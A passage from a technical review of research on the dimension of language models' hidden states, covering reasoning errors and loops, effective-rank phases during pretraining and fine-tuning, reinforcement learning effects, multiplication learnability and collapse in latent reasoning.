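Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *REMA*, averaged the hidden states of each generated answer into one point per layer. Right and wrong answers both formed clouds of points with a dimension far below the model's width, so low dimension did not distinguish them. But wrong answers were 21% to 73% further from their nearest right answers than right answers were from each other, depending on the model and task.

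These right and wrong answers came from different questions. If hard questions occupy their own region of the space, wrong answers will lie far from right ones even if errors themselves have no distinct geometry. The labels are also doubtful, because Qwen3 4B scored only 22% on school mathematics under a strict exact-match rule, and some of its "wrong" solutions were probably right answers in another format.

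Differences within a solution are harder to attribute to the question. According to *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, right and wrong mathematics solutions follow similar paths in their early steps and diverge late. Partway through a solution, a classifier could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning model's hidden states generally changed more along correct solutions than along incorrect ones, especially near the end. The gap was small in a model without reasoning training. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) instead treats the first error as a sudden departure from the usual pattern of steps. Both accounts can be true, since hidden states can move less over a whole solution and still make one unusual jump. Neither pattern is itself a loss of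 dimension, because the size and order of steps can change while the dimension stays the same.

Distances between raw hidden states can also be misleading. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) says that a few outlier coordinates often dominate these distances without affecting predictions. It therefore multiplies the difference between two states by the model's output matrix before measuring its length, so that the distance measures only how much the logits change.

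### What happens before and during a loop

Loops avoid some of the problems of labelling answers as right or wrong, because a model that repeats itself until it reaches its length limit has clearly failed. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems, including long division and logical paradoxes, to provoke loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looped on 56% of them and on 7% of questions from a broad graduate-level exam.

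To track how the model fell into loops, they averaged the last-layer states of each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. Before the model repeated any statement word for word, its sentences began to cycle through the same few clusters, repeating ideas in different wording. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent. Once verbatim repetition began, the entropy of the next token fell towards zero and, as described earlier, the states of matching tokens converged.

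This change gives some warning. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to score each sentence's average state for signs of looping. A running total S then accumulates scores x that exceed their normal level r:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

An alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the alarm detected 76% of statement loops, on average about 1,900 tokens before the repetition, but it also sounded for 28% of normal solutions. On the graduate-level exam, about 6% of answers ended in statement loops. At the same rates, 1,000 such questions would produce about 46 correct alarms and 263 false ones.

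The near-identical states inside a loop are weak evidence that collapse causes looping. A transformer computes each state from the text so far, so the same word after many copies of the same passage will usually have much the same state. The states might converge in the same way if the model were given a repetitive document written by someone else. The earlier cycling between clusters is more informative, but it too could arise because the sentences are already similar in meaning.

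### Why models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace loops to errors in learning. They tested models on mathematics contest problems. When always choosing the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its solutions, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it had learned from, looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest. In one case, they gave the larger model the small model's text up to just before its final loop. The larger model avoided the loop and made progress, so the text alone did not make a loop inevitable.

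Their main mechanism depends on whether a model can distinguish between situations. Suppose the right next step has a probability of 0.7 in the training data and restarting has a probability of 0.3. If the model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Restarting, at 0.3, is then the most likely choice, so a model that always takes the most likely choice restarts every time.

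Pipis and colleagues say this can happen when a model's representation "collapses many distinct contexts". That would be degradation in the strict sense, but their evidence comes from outputs and probabilities, not from the dimension of hidden states. In an artificial path-finding task, the difficulty came from training, since the model was large enough to represent the solution.

Loops can also arise without such a loss. In another version of the task, the model had to try five branches at random until it found the goal. It learned to give the branches nearly equal probabilities, but its slight preferences persisted from one visit to the next. When it always took the most likely branch, it kept returning to the same branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time. With random sampling it succeeded about 99% of the time, so it had kept the information it needed.

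Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen itself. Duan and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the first tokens and the most recent ones, and in a loop the recent tokens repeat the same passage. Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. This barely affected the start of a solution, but after several repetitions the probability of continuing the loop rose towards 1. Repetition can therefore cause the low entropy inside a loop, even if an earlier loss of distinctions helped to start the loop.

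### Cause, confidence, or length and difficulty

Three explanations could account for a correlation between dimension and errors. Collapse may cause errors by removing a distinction the answer depends on. Confidence may lower dimension because fewer continuations remain plausible. Length and difficulty may affect both dimension and errors, since hard problems tend to produce longer solutions and more mistakes.

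Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem controls for differences in difficulty between problems. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) subtracts the average activation of a problem's correct solutions from that of its incorrect ones. Solution length can still affect the result because the averages run over all tokens, which gives longer solutions more weight. The method then keeps a chosen number of directions in which these differences vary most, so the low dimension of its "error subspace" is partly set by that choice. *The Geometry of Reasoning* uses the model's cross-entropy to adjust its measure of movement for difficulty. This may remove the effects of both confidence and difficulty, making it hard to tell which mattered.

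Comparisons between solutions also need to control for length. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* stretches every solution onto a scale from 0% to 100%, which aligns the solutions but does not make a 500-token answer comparable to a 5,000-token one. Viswanathan and colleagues used the dimension at each layer to detect jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, and their results varied greatly with the prompt lengths they chose. On one dataset, with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, dimension was 92% accurate and entropy 65%. Within narrow bands of shorter prompts, dimension was 59–68% accurate and entropy 88–98%. Shorter prompts make dimension estimates noisier, and the narrow bands also remove any help from differences in length.

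A compressed layer can still contain information that ordinary probes fail to read, so poor probe accuracy there does not establish that collapse causes errors. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* found that ordinary probes did much worse at the last layer of DeepSeek-R1 on logic problems, but probes based on hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry suited to tree-like structures, remained accurate.

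| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong solutions to the same problem | Differences in difficulty between problems | Length, confidence and the direction of cause |
| Equal numbers of tokens, taken before the first error | Total length, and the error as a cause of the narrowing | Confidence and difficulty |
| Solutions matched for next-token entropy | Confidence, as far as entropy measures it | Length, difficulty and the direction of cause |
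| Two models continuing the same text | The text alone as the cause of a loop | Which difference between the models matters |
| A change to the hidden states with the text held fixed | The error as a cause of the narrowing | Side effects of the change, including on confidence |

None of the dimension studies above combines the first three controls. A stronger test would sample many solutions to each problem, cut them at the same token before any error, and match them for entropy. If the solutions that later failed still had a lower dimension, the difference would be much less likely to come from confidence, length or difficulty. Showing that the lower dimension caused the failures would still require changing the dimension.

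## How dimension changes during training

The dimension of a model's hidden states changes during training. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, so researchers can track dimension and ability together in one model, without differences in size or architecture. In the best-studied models, effective rank falls, rises and falls again during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages can raise or lower it.

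### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues followed two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens through the model and computed the effective rank of the last-token states at the last layer. The models' prediction error fell almost steadily throughout training, but effective rank went through three phases:

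1. Warmup. Effective rank dropped sharply while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still increasing. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2-7B wrote repetitive text that ignored its context.
2. Expansion, which they call "entropy-seeking". Effective rank grew two- to threefold.
3. Compression, or "compression-seeking". Effective rank fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions.

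The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, and it did not depend on the number, length or source of the passages. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training, so there may be more than three phases.

The repetitive output in the first phase is weak evidence of degradation, because a model that has trained for 1,000 steps has few useful distinctions to lose. The early collapse also depends on the starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes models trained on time series. A model with random starting weights went through the collapse and expansion, while one that started from a pretrained language model skipped the collapse. The second model's effective rank on text fell sharply, which the paper interprets as forgetting language. That fall is a better candidate for degradation, because the model had already learned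 language.

The dimension of hidden states can also vary widely between untrained models. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the participation ratio of the tokens within each document. They excluded the first few tokens and any with extremely long vectors, so massive activations cannot explain the results. In most networks with small random weights, a document's tokens narrowed towards a few directions in the deeper layers, while with large random weights they mostly spread out like noise. Eight trained models from five families all had participation ratios of about 117, although their widths ranged from 1,536 to 5,120. Training could therefore either raise or lower the dimension of a prompt cloud, depending on the starting weights.

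*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that effective rank in Pythia models was nearly the same across layers at first, and that a low point formed in the middle layers as training went on.

### Memorised phrases and longer questions

To find out what the Pythia models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared them with a reference model. The reference model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed it there. On the trivia questions they used, this stretch was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The Pythia models' probabilities became more similar to the reference model's during the expansion phase. The similarity peaked near the end of that phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that expansion helps a model to memorise short phrases.

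Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science quiz, improved in both the expansion and compression phases. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact without answer options, accuracy rose suddenly once memorisation had levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues attribute this to better use of long contexts, meaning a whole question instead of its last few words. TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge, so the improvement could partly reflect the model having learned more facts.

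Across checkpoints, effective rank correlated with SciQ accuracy at −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2-1B. This is limited evidence that compression improves accuracy, because accuracy tends to rise with training, and almost any quantity that falls over training will correlate negatively with accuracy. The reported p-values are also hard to interpret because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. SciQ accuracy had already improved during expansion, so compression was not necessary for that part of the gain.

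### How the phases might arise

Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a tiny linear model that sorts inputs into classes, which stand for possible next tokens. Some classes are much more common than others, and the model has fewer feature dimensions than classes. The common classes separate first. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about those classes. By the time the rare classes separate, no unused directions are left, so the model encodes them largely along the dominant directions and effective rank falls.

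The final compression did not occur if all classes were equally common or if there were enough dimensions. It also disappeared when squared error replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

Their analysis gives the rate at which each singular value σ of the features grows:

rate of change of σᵢ = η gᵢ σᵢ (up to sign)

Here η is the learning rate, and gᵢ depends on the model's current errors. Large singular values therefore tend to grow faster, but this alone does not lower effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both double, their shares of the variance remain 80% and 20%. Variance concentrates only if gᵢ is also larger for the dominant direction. This happens in the simulation, but the formula does not guarantee it. The model also has no attention, and its inputs are all perpendicular to each other, so it shows only one way the phases could arise.

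### Removing the directions of greatest variance

If compression concentrates variance in a few directions, it is natural to assume that those directions hold what the model has learned. The direction-removal test described earlier for OLMo-2-7B counts against this, and Li and colleagues got similar SciQ results for other models:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
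|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |

With only the top ten directions, the models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing those ten raised Pythia-1B's score by 1.1 points, which is too small a gain to suggest that they were harmful.

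A direction can have high variance without affecting the choice between answers. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x and y. The model gives "yes" a score of x + y and "no" a score of x − y. If x has a standard deviation of 100 and y is always 1 or −1, then x accounts for 99.99% of the variance. But x raises or lowers both scores equally, so removing it changes no answers. Only y determines the answer, and removing it leaves the two options tied. The participation ratio of these hidden states is about 1.0 because nearly all their variance lies along x.

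The test does not show that the leading directions are less useful than others. Pythia-1B has a width of 2,048, so keeping only ten directions removes 2,038 of them, rather than ten. Keeping ten randomly chosen directions might reduce accuracy just as much. The leading directions might also contain useful information that is duplicated elsewhere.

The results of Li and colleagues support the claim that the models need directions beyond the first fifty. They do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that the models need the full spectrum, because Li and colleagues did not remove the directions of least variance separately. A fall in effective rank during training could therefore mean that variance has grown in directions that hardly matter for a task, while the directions that matter are unchanged.

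### Fine-tuning on examples and preferences

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues measured effective rank through three such stages of a Tülu model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Effective rank rose steadily during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It also rose steadily during the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. They point out that the DPO loss has the same form as the loss in contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate matching and non-matching examples and also raises the rank of image representations.

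They associate this expansion with worse performance on unfamiliar data. To test this, they fine-tuned different pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Later checkpoints gave better results on held-out conversations from the same dataset, but results on a different dataset levelled off or became slightly worse. On general chat prompts, the model's win rate against a version fine-tuned on that second dataset fell from 14% to 9%.

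However, the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, not the increase in effective rank caused by fine-tuning. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but they also differed in everything else that pretraining changes. The results show that heavily pretrained models can be more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, but not that expansion causes this sensitivity. The experiment did not cover DPO.

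Supervised fine-tuning does not always raise effective rank. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, put a model through four stages of it and measured effective rank as a fraction of the model's width. To measure future learning, they gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task:

| Checkpoint | Effective rank / width | Score on target tasks | Score on a newly learned task |
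|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| After safety | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

Liu and colleagues pooled the tokens of a fixed set of prompts and responses into a cloud, whereas the Tülu cloud contains only the last token of each text. They also mostly trained small add-on matrices in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Liu and colleagues' paper gives few details of the runs behind its figures, so its results need replication.

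Its argument about future learning is still useful. Suppose a later task depends on a direction in which the hidden states now vary very little. If the standard deviation along that direction is 0.1 instead of 1, a classifier needs a weight ten times larger to get the same effect. The low variance could therefore be task-specific compression for the present task, which the model still does well, but degradation for the later task, because the distinctions that task needs become harder to learn from.

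### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Effective rank fell steadily during the third Tülu stage, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and training reinforces the correct ones.

Li and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. For each problem they drew N = 512 answers, of which c were correct, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

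pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On a set of mathematics contest problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning beat its starting point at k = 16. At k = 256, the starting model was better.

A model can become more reliable while the range of problems it can ever solve shrinks. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model solves about 28% of the problems with 16 attempts at each and about 99% with 256, while the second solves 60% however many attempts it gets.

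The fall in effective rank might explain the lower pass@256, but the two can change independently. Sampling at a lower temperature makes answers less varied without changing the model's hidden state for any given text. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses the same loss of diversity using only output probabilities. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes that hidden states contribute to this loss of diversity. It found that the hidden states from which the model predicts its next tokens often point in similar directions. When they do, part of each update tends to make the model more confident in whatever it sampled.

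### Using hidden states to guide exploration

Several groups have tried to preserve variety during reinforcement learning by rewarding it in the hidden states. In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure exploration by the effective rank of the hidden states in a response. They use the rank's velocity, or how quickly it changes as the response grows, as a measure of how well the model develops an idea. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so they argue that a model can improve at both exploring and developing ideas. Their method adds a bonus based on both measures to the training signal and uses the change in velocity to set the balance between them. It improved results across several models, by as much as 21.4 points on a Chinese university entrance exam.

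Their measurements of ordinary reinforcement learning disagree with those of Li and colleagues. *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, the project page for an earlier version of the work, reports that effective rank across the whole dataset rose together with validation scores. The difference may come from which hidden states were measured, since these come from responses the model writes during training. If the responses become longer or more varied, their effective rank can rise even if the model represents any fixed text in fewer dimensions. Length also affects the bonus, because a longer response can span more directions.

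In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a narrowing, but with a different measure. They fit a matrix that predicts features of each hidden state from those of the previous state. The size of each eigenvalue indicates how quickly one component of the state grows or fades, and their measure is the variance of these sizes. In models that process images and text, this variance fell quickly over the first 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, as did next-token entropy. Rewarding higher variance in successful solutions improved results. On six mathematics benchmarks, their method beat the best earlier one by 4.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 6.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Math.

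This agrees with the Tülu result only in direction, because the measure is not an effective dimension. For example, if the states rotate at constant speed in many planes at once, the measure is zero because every eigenvalue has size 1, yet the states can be spread evenly over many directions.

Making hidden states more alike can also improve performance. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded correct solutions for having similar last-layer states at one chosen token. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 points in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, respectively, and pass@k also rose. Different routes to the same answer may not need different states at that token, so the lost variation may have been irrelevant. A higher pass@k therefore doesn't always require more varied hidden states, and it may matter which variation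 a method preserves.

### Intrinsic dimension of a task

In research on training, "intrinsic dimension" also means the smallest number of trainable parameters that lets a model reach a chosen accuracy on a task. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare 14 styles of written solution, training Gemma-3 models on the same school mathematics problems.

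To limit the number of trainable parameters, they used LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a small r means few trainable numbers. In a model with a width of 1,000, corrections with r = 1 to 50 square matrices have 2 × 50 × 1,000 = 100,000 parameters. Prasad and colleagues varied r and the set of corrected matrices, then recorded the smallest number of parameters with which accuracy on the training problems reached a fixed threshold. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 63%. Accuracy in this table is an average over six test sets, for a model trained at full capacity:

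| Style of training solution | Parameters needed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7.2% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 million | 22.1% |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 million | 32.6% |
| Unrestricted reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 42.0% |
| A program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46.2% |

Across all 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters tended to give higher test accuracy (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.75 for the 1-billion-parameter model). Solution length was a poor predictor of accuracy for both models. When half of the one- or two-sentence solutions led to wrong answers, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2,730 million. Written reasoning did not help on a set of visual and pattern puzzles, where training on answers alone required the fewest parameters and gave the best results.

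The correlation is strong partly because all styles must reach the same threshold, and a style that produces high accuracy at full capacity will usually reach it with fewer parameters. Still, the results support the idea that good explanations make a task easier to learn.

Prasad and colleagues use "intrinsic dimension" for a count of adjustable weights, which they distinguish from the dimension of a set of points that the Levina–Bickel estimator measures. Suppose a hidden state has 100 independent coordinates with equal variance, and a single trainable number g multiplies all but the first. Changing g from 0 to 1 raises the effective rank from 1 to 100, the largest change possible, by adjusting only one parameter. Conversely, training could adjust millions of parameters to rotate the points without changing their dimension. The finding that reasoning chains lower a task's intrinsic dimension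 therefore does not show that hidden states occupy fewer dimensions during reasoning, and is not evidence for the low-dimensional trajectories that Ma and colleagues reported.

### What checkpoints can establish about cause

Checkpoints show the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. If an ability appears before effective rank falls, the fall cannot have been necessary for it. But if the two change together, training may have caused both without either causing the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Their evidence linking reinforcement learning to lower rank comes from a single sequence of stages in the Tülu model, and the training objective, data and starting weights all changed from one stage to the next.

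Experiments that vary the training give stronger evidence. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models of 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some models first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data, such as formal logic proofs. All the models went through expansion and then compression. The model that started with logic had the lowest effective rank during compression. It also had the best average score on 17 language tasks, at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on text. Pruning 40% of the weights lowered its score by 14.4%, compared with 24.7% for the text-only model.

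Lower effective rank is therefore compatible with better skills. Based on one full run per condition, the early data appear to have caused the differences, but they may have improved skills and lowered effective rank through separate mechanisms. Overall prediction error is unlikely to explain the better skills, because a model first trained on artificial bracket languages had the same final perplexity as the logic model but scored only 80.3%.

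In *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, Kang (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, a task where accuracy on new examples can rise long after a model has learned its training examples. During this delayed improvement, called grokking, effective rank fell mostly in the later layers. When Kang froze the first layer's weights so that the layer could not learn to compress, the model still generalised, and the compression moved to later layers. Generalisation therefore did not require compression in the first layer. The experiment does not show whether the model could have generalised without compressing anywhere, because the later layers were still free to compress.

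## Experiments that prevent or reverse collapse

If hidden states that occupy too few dimensions cause reasoning errors, making them occupy more should reduce the errors. Several groups have tried this, either during training or while a model is solving a problem. Some of their methods improve accuracy a great deal, but each one also changes something else, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the added dimensions.

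### A penalty for low variation

Arefin and colleagues tested their hypothesis about multiplication by adding a penalty to the usual next-token loss. They call it Seq-VCR, for sequential variance-covariance regularisation. At each token position, it uses the covariance matrix C of the hidden states across the problems in a training batch. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the penalty for coordinate k is

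λ₁ max(0, 1 − √C_kk) + λ₂ (sum of C_kj² over all other coordinates j)

The first term penalizes a standard deviation below 1, and the second penalizes coordinates for varying together. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Doubling every vector reduces the first term to zero, but the points still lie on a line. The doubling also raises the squared covariance from 0.06 to 1, so the second term discourages the coordinates from varying together more strongly than before.

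Arefin and colleagues diagnosed collapse by measuring matrix-based entropy over the tokens of one sequence, whereas the penalty spreads out the hidden states of different problems at the same position. Entropy within sequences nevertheless rose in the middle layers.

They combined the penalty with pause tokens, which are dummy tokens between the question and the answer that give a model extra positions at which to compute. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Small, with two pause tokens where used, got the following shares of products entirely right:

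| Training | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Penalty | 52% | 0% |
| Penalty and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Written chain of thought | 100% | 100% |

The penalty alone raised entropy on five-digit problems but left accuracy at zero, so higher entropy was not enough to produce correct answers. This accuracy measure is coarse, though, because an answer counts only if all ten digits are right. A model that always got seven digits right and guessed the other three would score 0.1%. The failing versions made most of their errors in the middle digits, which require the most intermediate results.

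The penalty may work by making the task easier to learn. The loss on five-digit problems levelled off with standard training but dropped suddenly with the penalty and pause tokens. The penalty worked when applied to the first layer or either of the last two, but not when applied to the layers in between, where entropy had fallen most. Arefin and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength for those layers, and a penalty on the first layer can still raise entropy in later ones.

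Results on other tasks were mixed. A one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 0% to 97.4%, and its average entropy rose by 10–20%. The results table lists only the penalty for this model, so the run may not have used pause tokens, which would mean they are not always necessary. On school word problems, the penalty and pause tokens raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy only from 19.1% to 20.2%, compared with 43.7% for written reasoning. When GPT-2 Small was trained from scratch on web text, the penalty raised entropy by 3–5% but did not improve the model's predictions.

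### Other explanations for failed multiplication

Later studies made multiplication learnable without a penalty for low variation. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trace the difficulty to a running value that the model must compute for each column:

running value = sum of the digit products in the column + carry from the previous column

The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest carries to the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In longer problems, the middle columns combine the most products and depend on digits that are far apart in the text.

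Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on four-digit multiplication. It got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both learned the outer digits, but the loss on the middle digits stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement, before the model learned to combine distant digits.

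An extra loss that trained two attention heads to predict the running value raised accuracy to 99%. Another model reached 100% after training on examples whose written steps were gradually removed. Linear probes recovered the running value much more accurately from this model than from the failed one. The failed model had probably never learned to compute the value, rather than computing it and then losing it through collapse.

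Spacing between digits can matter just as much. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on four-digit multiplication. One run without spaces between digits reached 1% accuracy, while three runs with spaces reached 78%, 80% and 89%. A likely reason is that the model predicts each digit from the hidden state of the space before it, and that state does not also have to represent a digit.

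The hidden states at these spaces formed a ring, with carries from 0 to 30 in order around it. A ring can keep 31 values apart in only two linear directions, so a model does not need many dimensions to hold a carry. In the last layer, the states grouped by output digit instead. This looks like task-specific compression, because the model no longer needs the carry to write that digit.

Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another problem, to test whether the model used these states. They paired problems with similar column sums but different carries and swapped the hidden state just before the thousands digit. For example, if a column's products sum to 100, a carry of 10 gives the digit 0 and a carry of 5 gives 5. Swapping the state after the third layer produced the digit implied by the new carry in 46% of cases, and swapping it after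 the fifth did so in 84%. This shows that the model uses the state, though the state may encode the column's total instead of the carry alone.

This result does not fully explain why pause tokens helped Arefin and colleagues. Their two pause tokens came before the whole answer, not before each digit, and did little without the penalty. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also attributes the long-range dependency to the layout, in which digits are written in a single line. With a two-dimensional layout, 321 parameters are enough for integer multiplication.

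The penalty is therefore one of several ways to make multiplication learnable. Because the other methods also work, the penalty's success does not show that low entropy was the original obstacle. Those methods may also have raised entropy, and measuring entropy in the models trained with them would show whether they did.

### Inducing a collapse and trying to repair it

*Force without transmission* reports a clear case of damage from collapse. It trained language models with 12 or 24 layers and a width of 128, and partway through training reduced the strength of their skip connections from 1 to 0.02. The tokens of a sequence then converged towards one direction, and the loss rose to about 7.6 nats, roughly that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Healthy models trained on the same data had losses 1.7 to 1.9 nats lower.

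Attention also became almost uniform. On a scale where 1 means equal weight on every token, its entropy was 0.94–0.99, compared with 0.65–0.69 in healthy models.

The study tried to reverse the collapse with three additional losses. One penalised high squared cosine similarity between tokens, and the other two used the centred stable rank through

Q = √(stable rank − 1)

The gradient of a penalty based on Q² shrinks as the tokens converge. When the stable rank falls from 1.01 to 1.0001, Q falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the gradient becomes ten times smaller. A "hinge" loss based on Q itself avoids this problem. Its gradient was about 9% as large as the ordinary training gradient, or 31% when the study quadrupled the hinge loss's weight.

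None of the losses restored the rank in any of the 18 collapsed networks, because the losses' gradients barely reached the weights that had to change. Once all tokens have the same vector, changing where a token attends has no effect on the output, so the ordinary loss provides no gradient for changing attention. The hinge loss produced a strong gradient in the first layers but a very weak one near the output, where the collapse became complete.

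Gradually returning the skip connections to full strength restored the rank in all 18 networks. The change immediately let gradients reach the attention weights, and further training then separated the tokens. Recovery required much stronger skip connections than those at which collapse had begun. Among the first eight networks, an immediate increase to 0.1 restored the rank in only two, while an increase to 0.6 restored it in all eight. Waiting longer before increasing the strength to 0.3 slowed or prevented recovery.

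The recovered networks still had losses 0.21 to 0.56 nats above those of healthy networks. Some of this gap may reflect training time lost during the collapse. Rank also recovered without treatment in eight other networks after a burst of training at 16 times the normal learning rate, but their losses remained 0.86 to 1.04 nats above healthy levels. A higher rank is therefore not enough to show that a model has recovered its abilities.

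These findings do not contradict the success of Seq-VCR, which trained models with intact skip connections. They also do not show that ordinary models suffer this kind of collapse. With the skip connections intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a lasting collapse in the small networks.

### Collapse in reasoning without words

Some models reason with continuous vectors instead of written steps. Coconut feeds the last hidden state back into the model as its next input, without converting it to a word. During training, these vectors, called latent thoughts, replace the written steps in stages. CODI also uses latent thoughts, but trains them by matching a hidden state from a version of the model that reasons in words.

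In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut on school mathematics with different numbers of latent thoughts. Accuracy generally rose as the number increased from one to four, but fell to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the latent thoughts were nearly identical to each other and had moved away from the vocabulary embeddings. When the researchers converted these thoughts into likely words, they found mostly numbers and few operators such as plus and minus.

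This is stronger evidence of degradation than low dimension alone, because the model needs information about which operation to perform. It is still not conclusive, because other parts of a model may be able to use information that the output matrix fails to decode.

To prevent the collapse, Wei and colleagues added a decoder that had to reproduce each written step from the corresponding latent thought. They trained it with the loss

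−(sum over steps k of ln P(written step k | latent thought k))

and removed it after training. With GPT-2, this raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, but CODI's only from 42.0% to 42.6%. The gains with CODI were larger in Llama models, at 3.4 points with one billion parameters and 3.0 points with eight billion. Training also remained stable with more latent thoughts.

The decoder keeps the vectors apart and also trains the model to store specific information in each one. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 models trained with and without this supervision. In two-dimensional projections, the supervision packed CODI's latent thoughts more tightly and reduced the spread of Coconut's later ones. It also made CODI's latent thoughts change less from one step to the next. Better accuracy therefore did not require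 a wider spread, but the comparison covered only working models, so it does not show what happened in the failed one.

The effect of collapse also depends on whether the model uses its latent thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed them from trained GPT-2 models:

| Model | Graph questions, with → without | School mathematics, with → without |
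|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Coconut with a disrupted training schedule | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Learned pause tokens instead of latent thoughts | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

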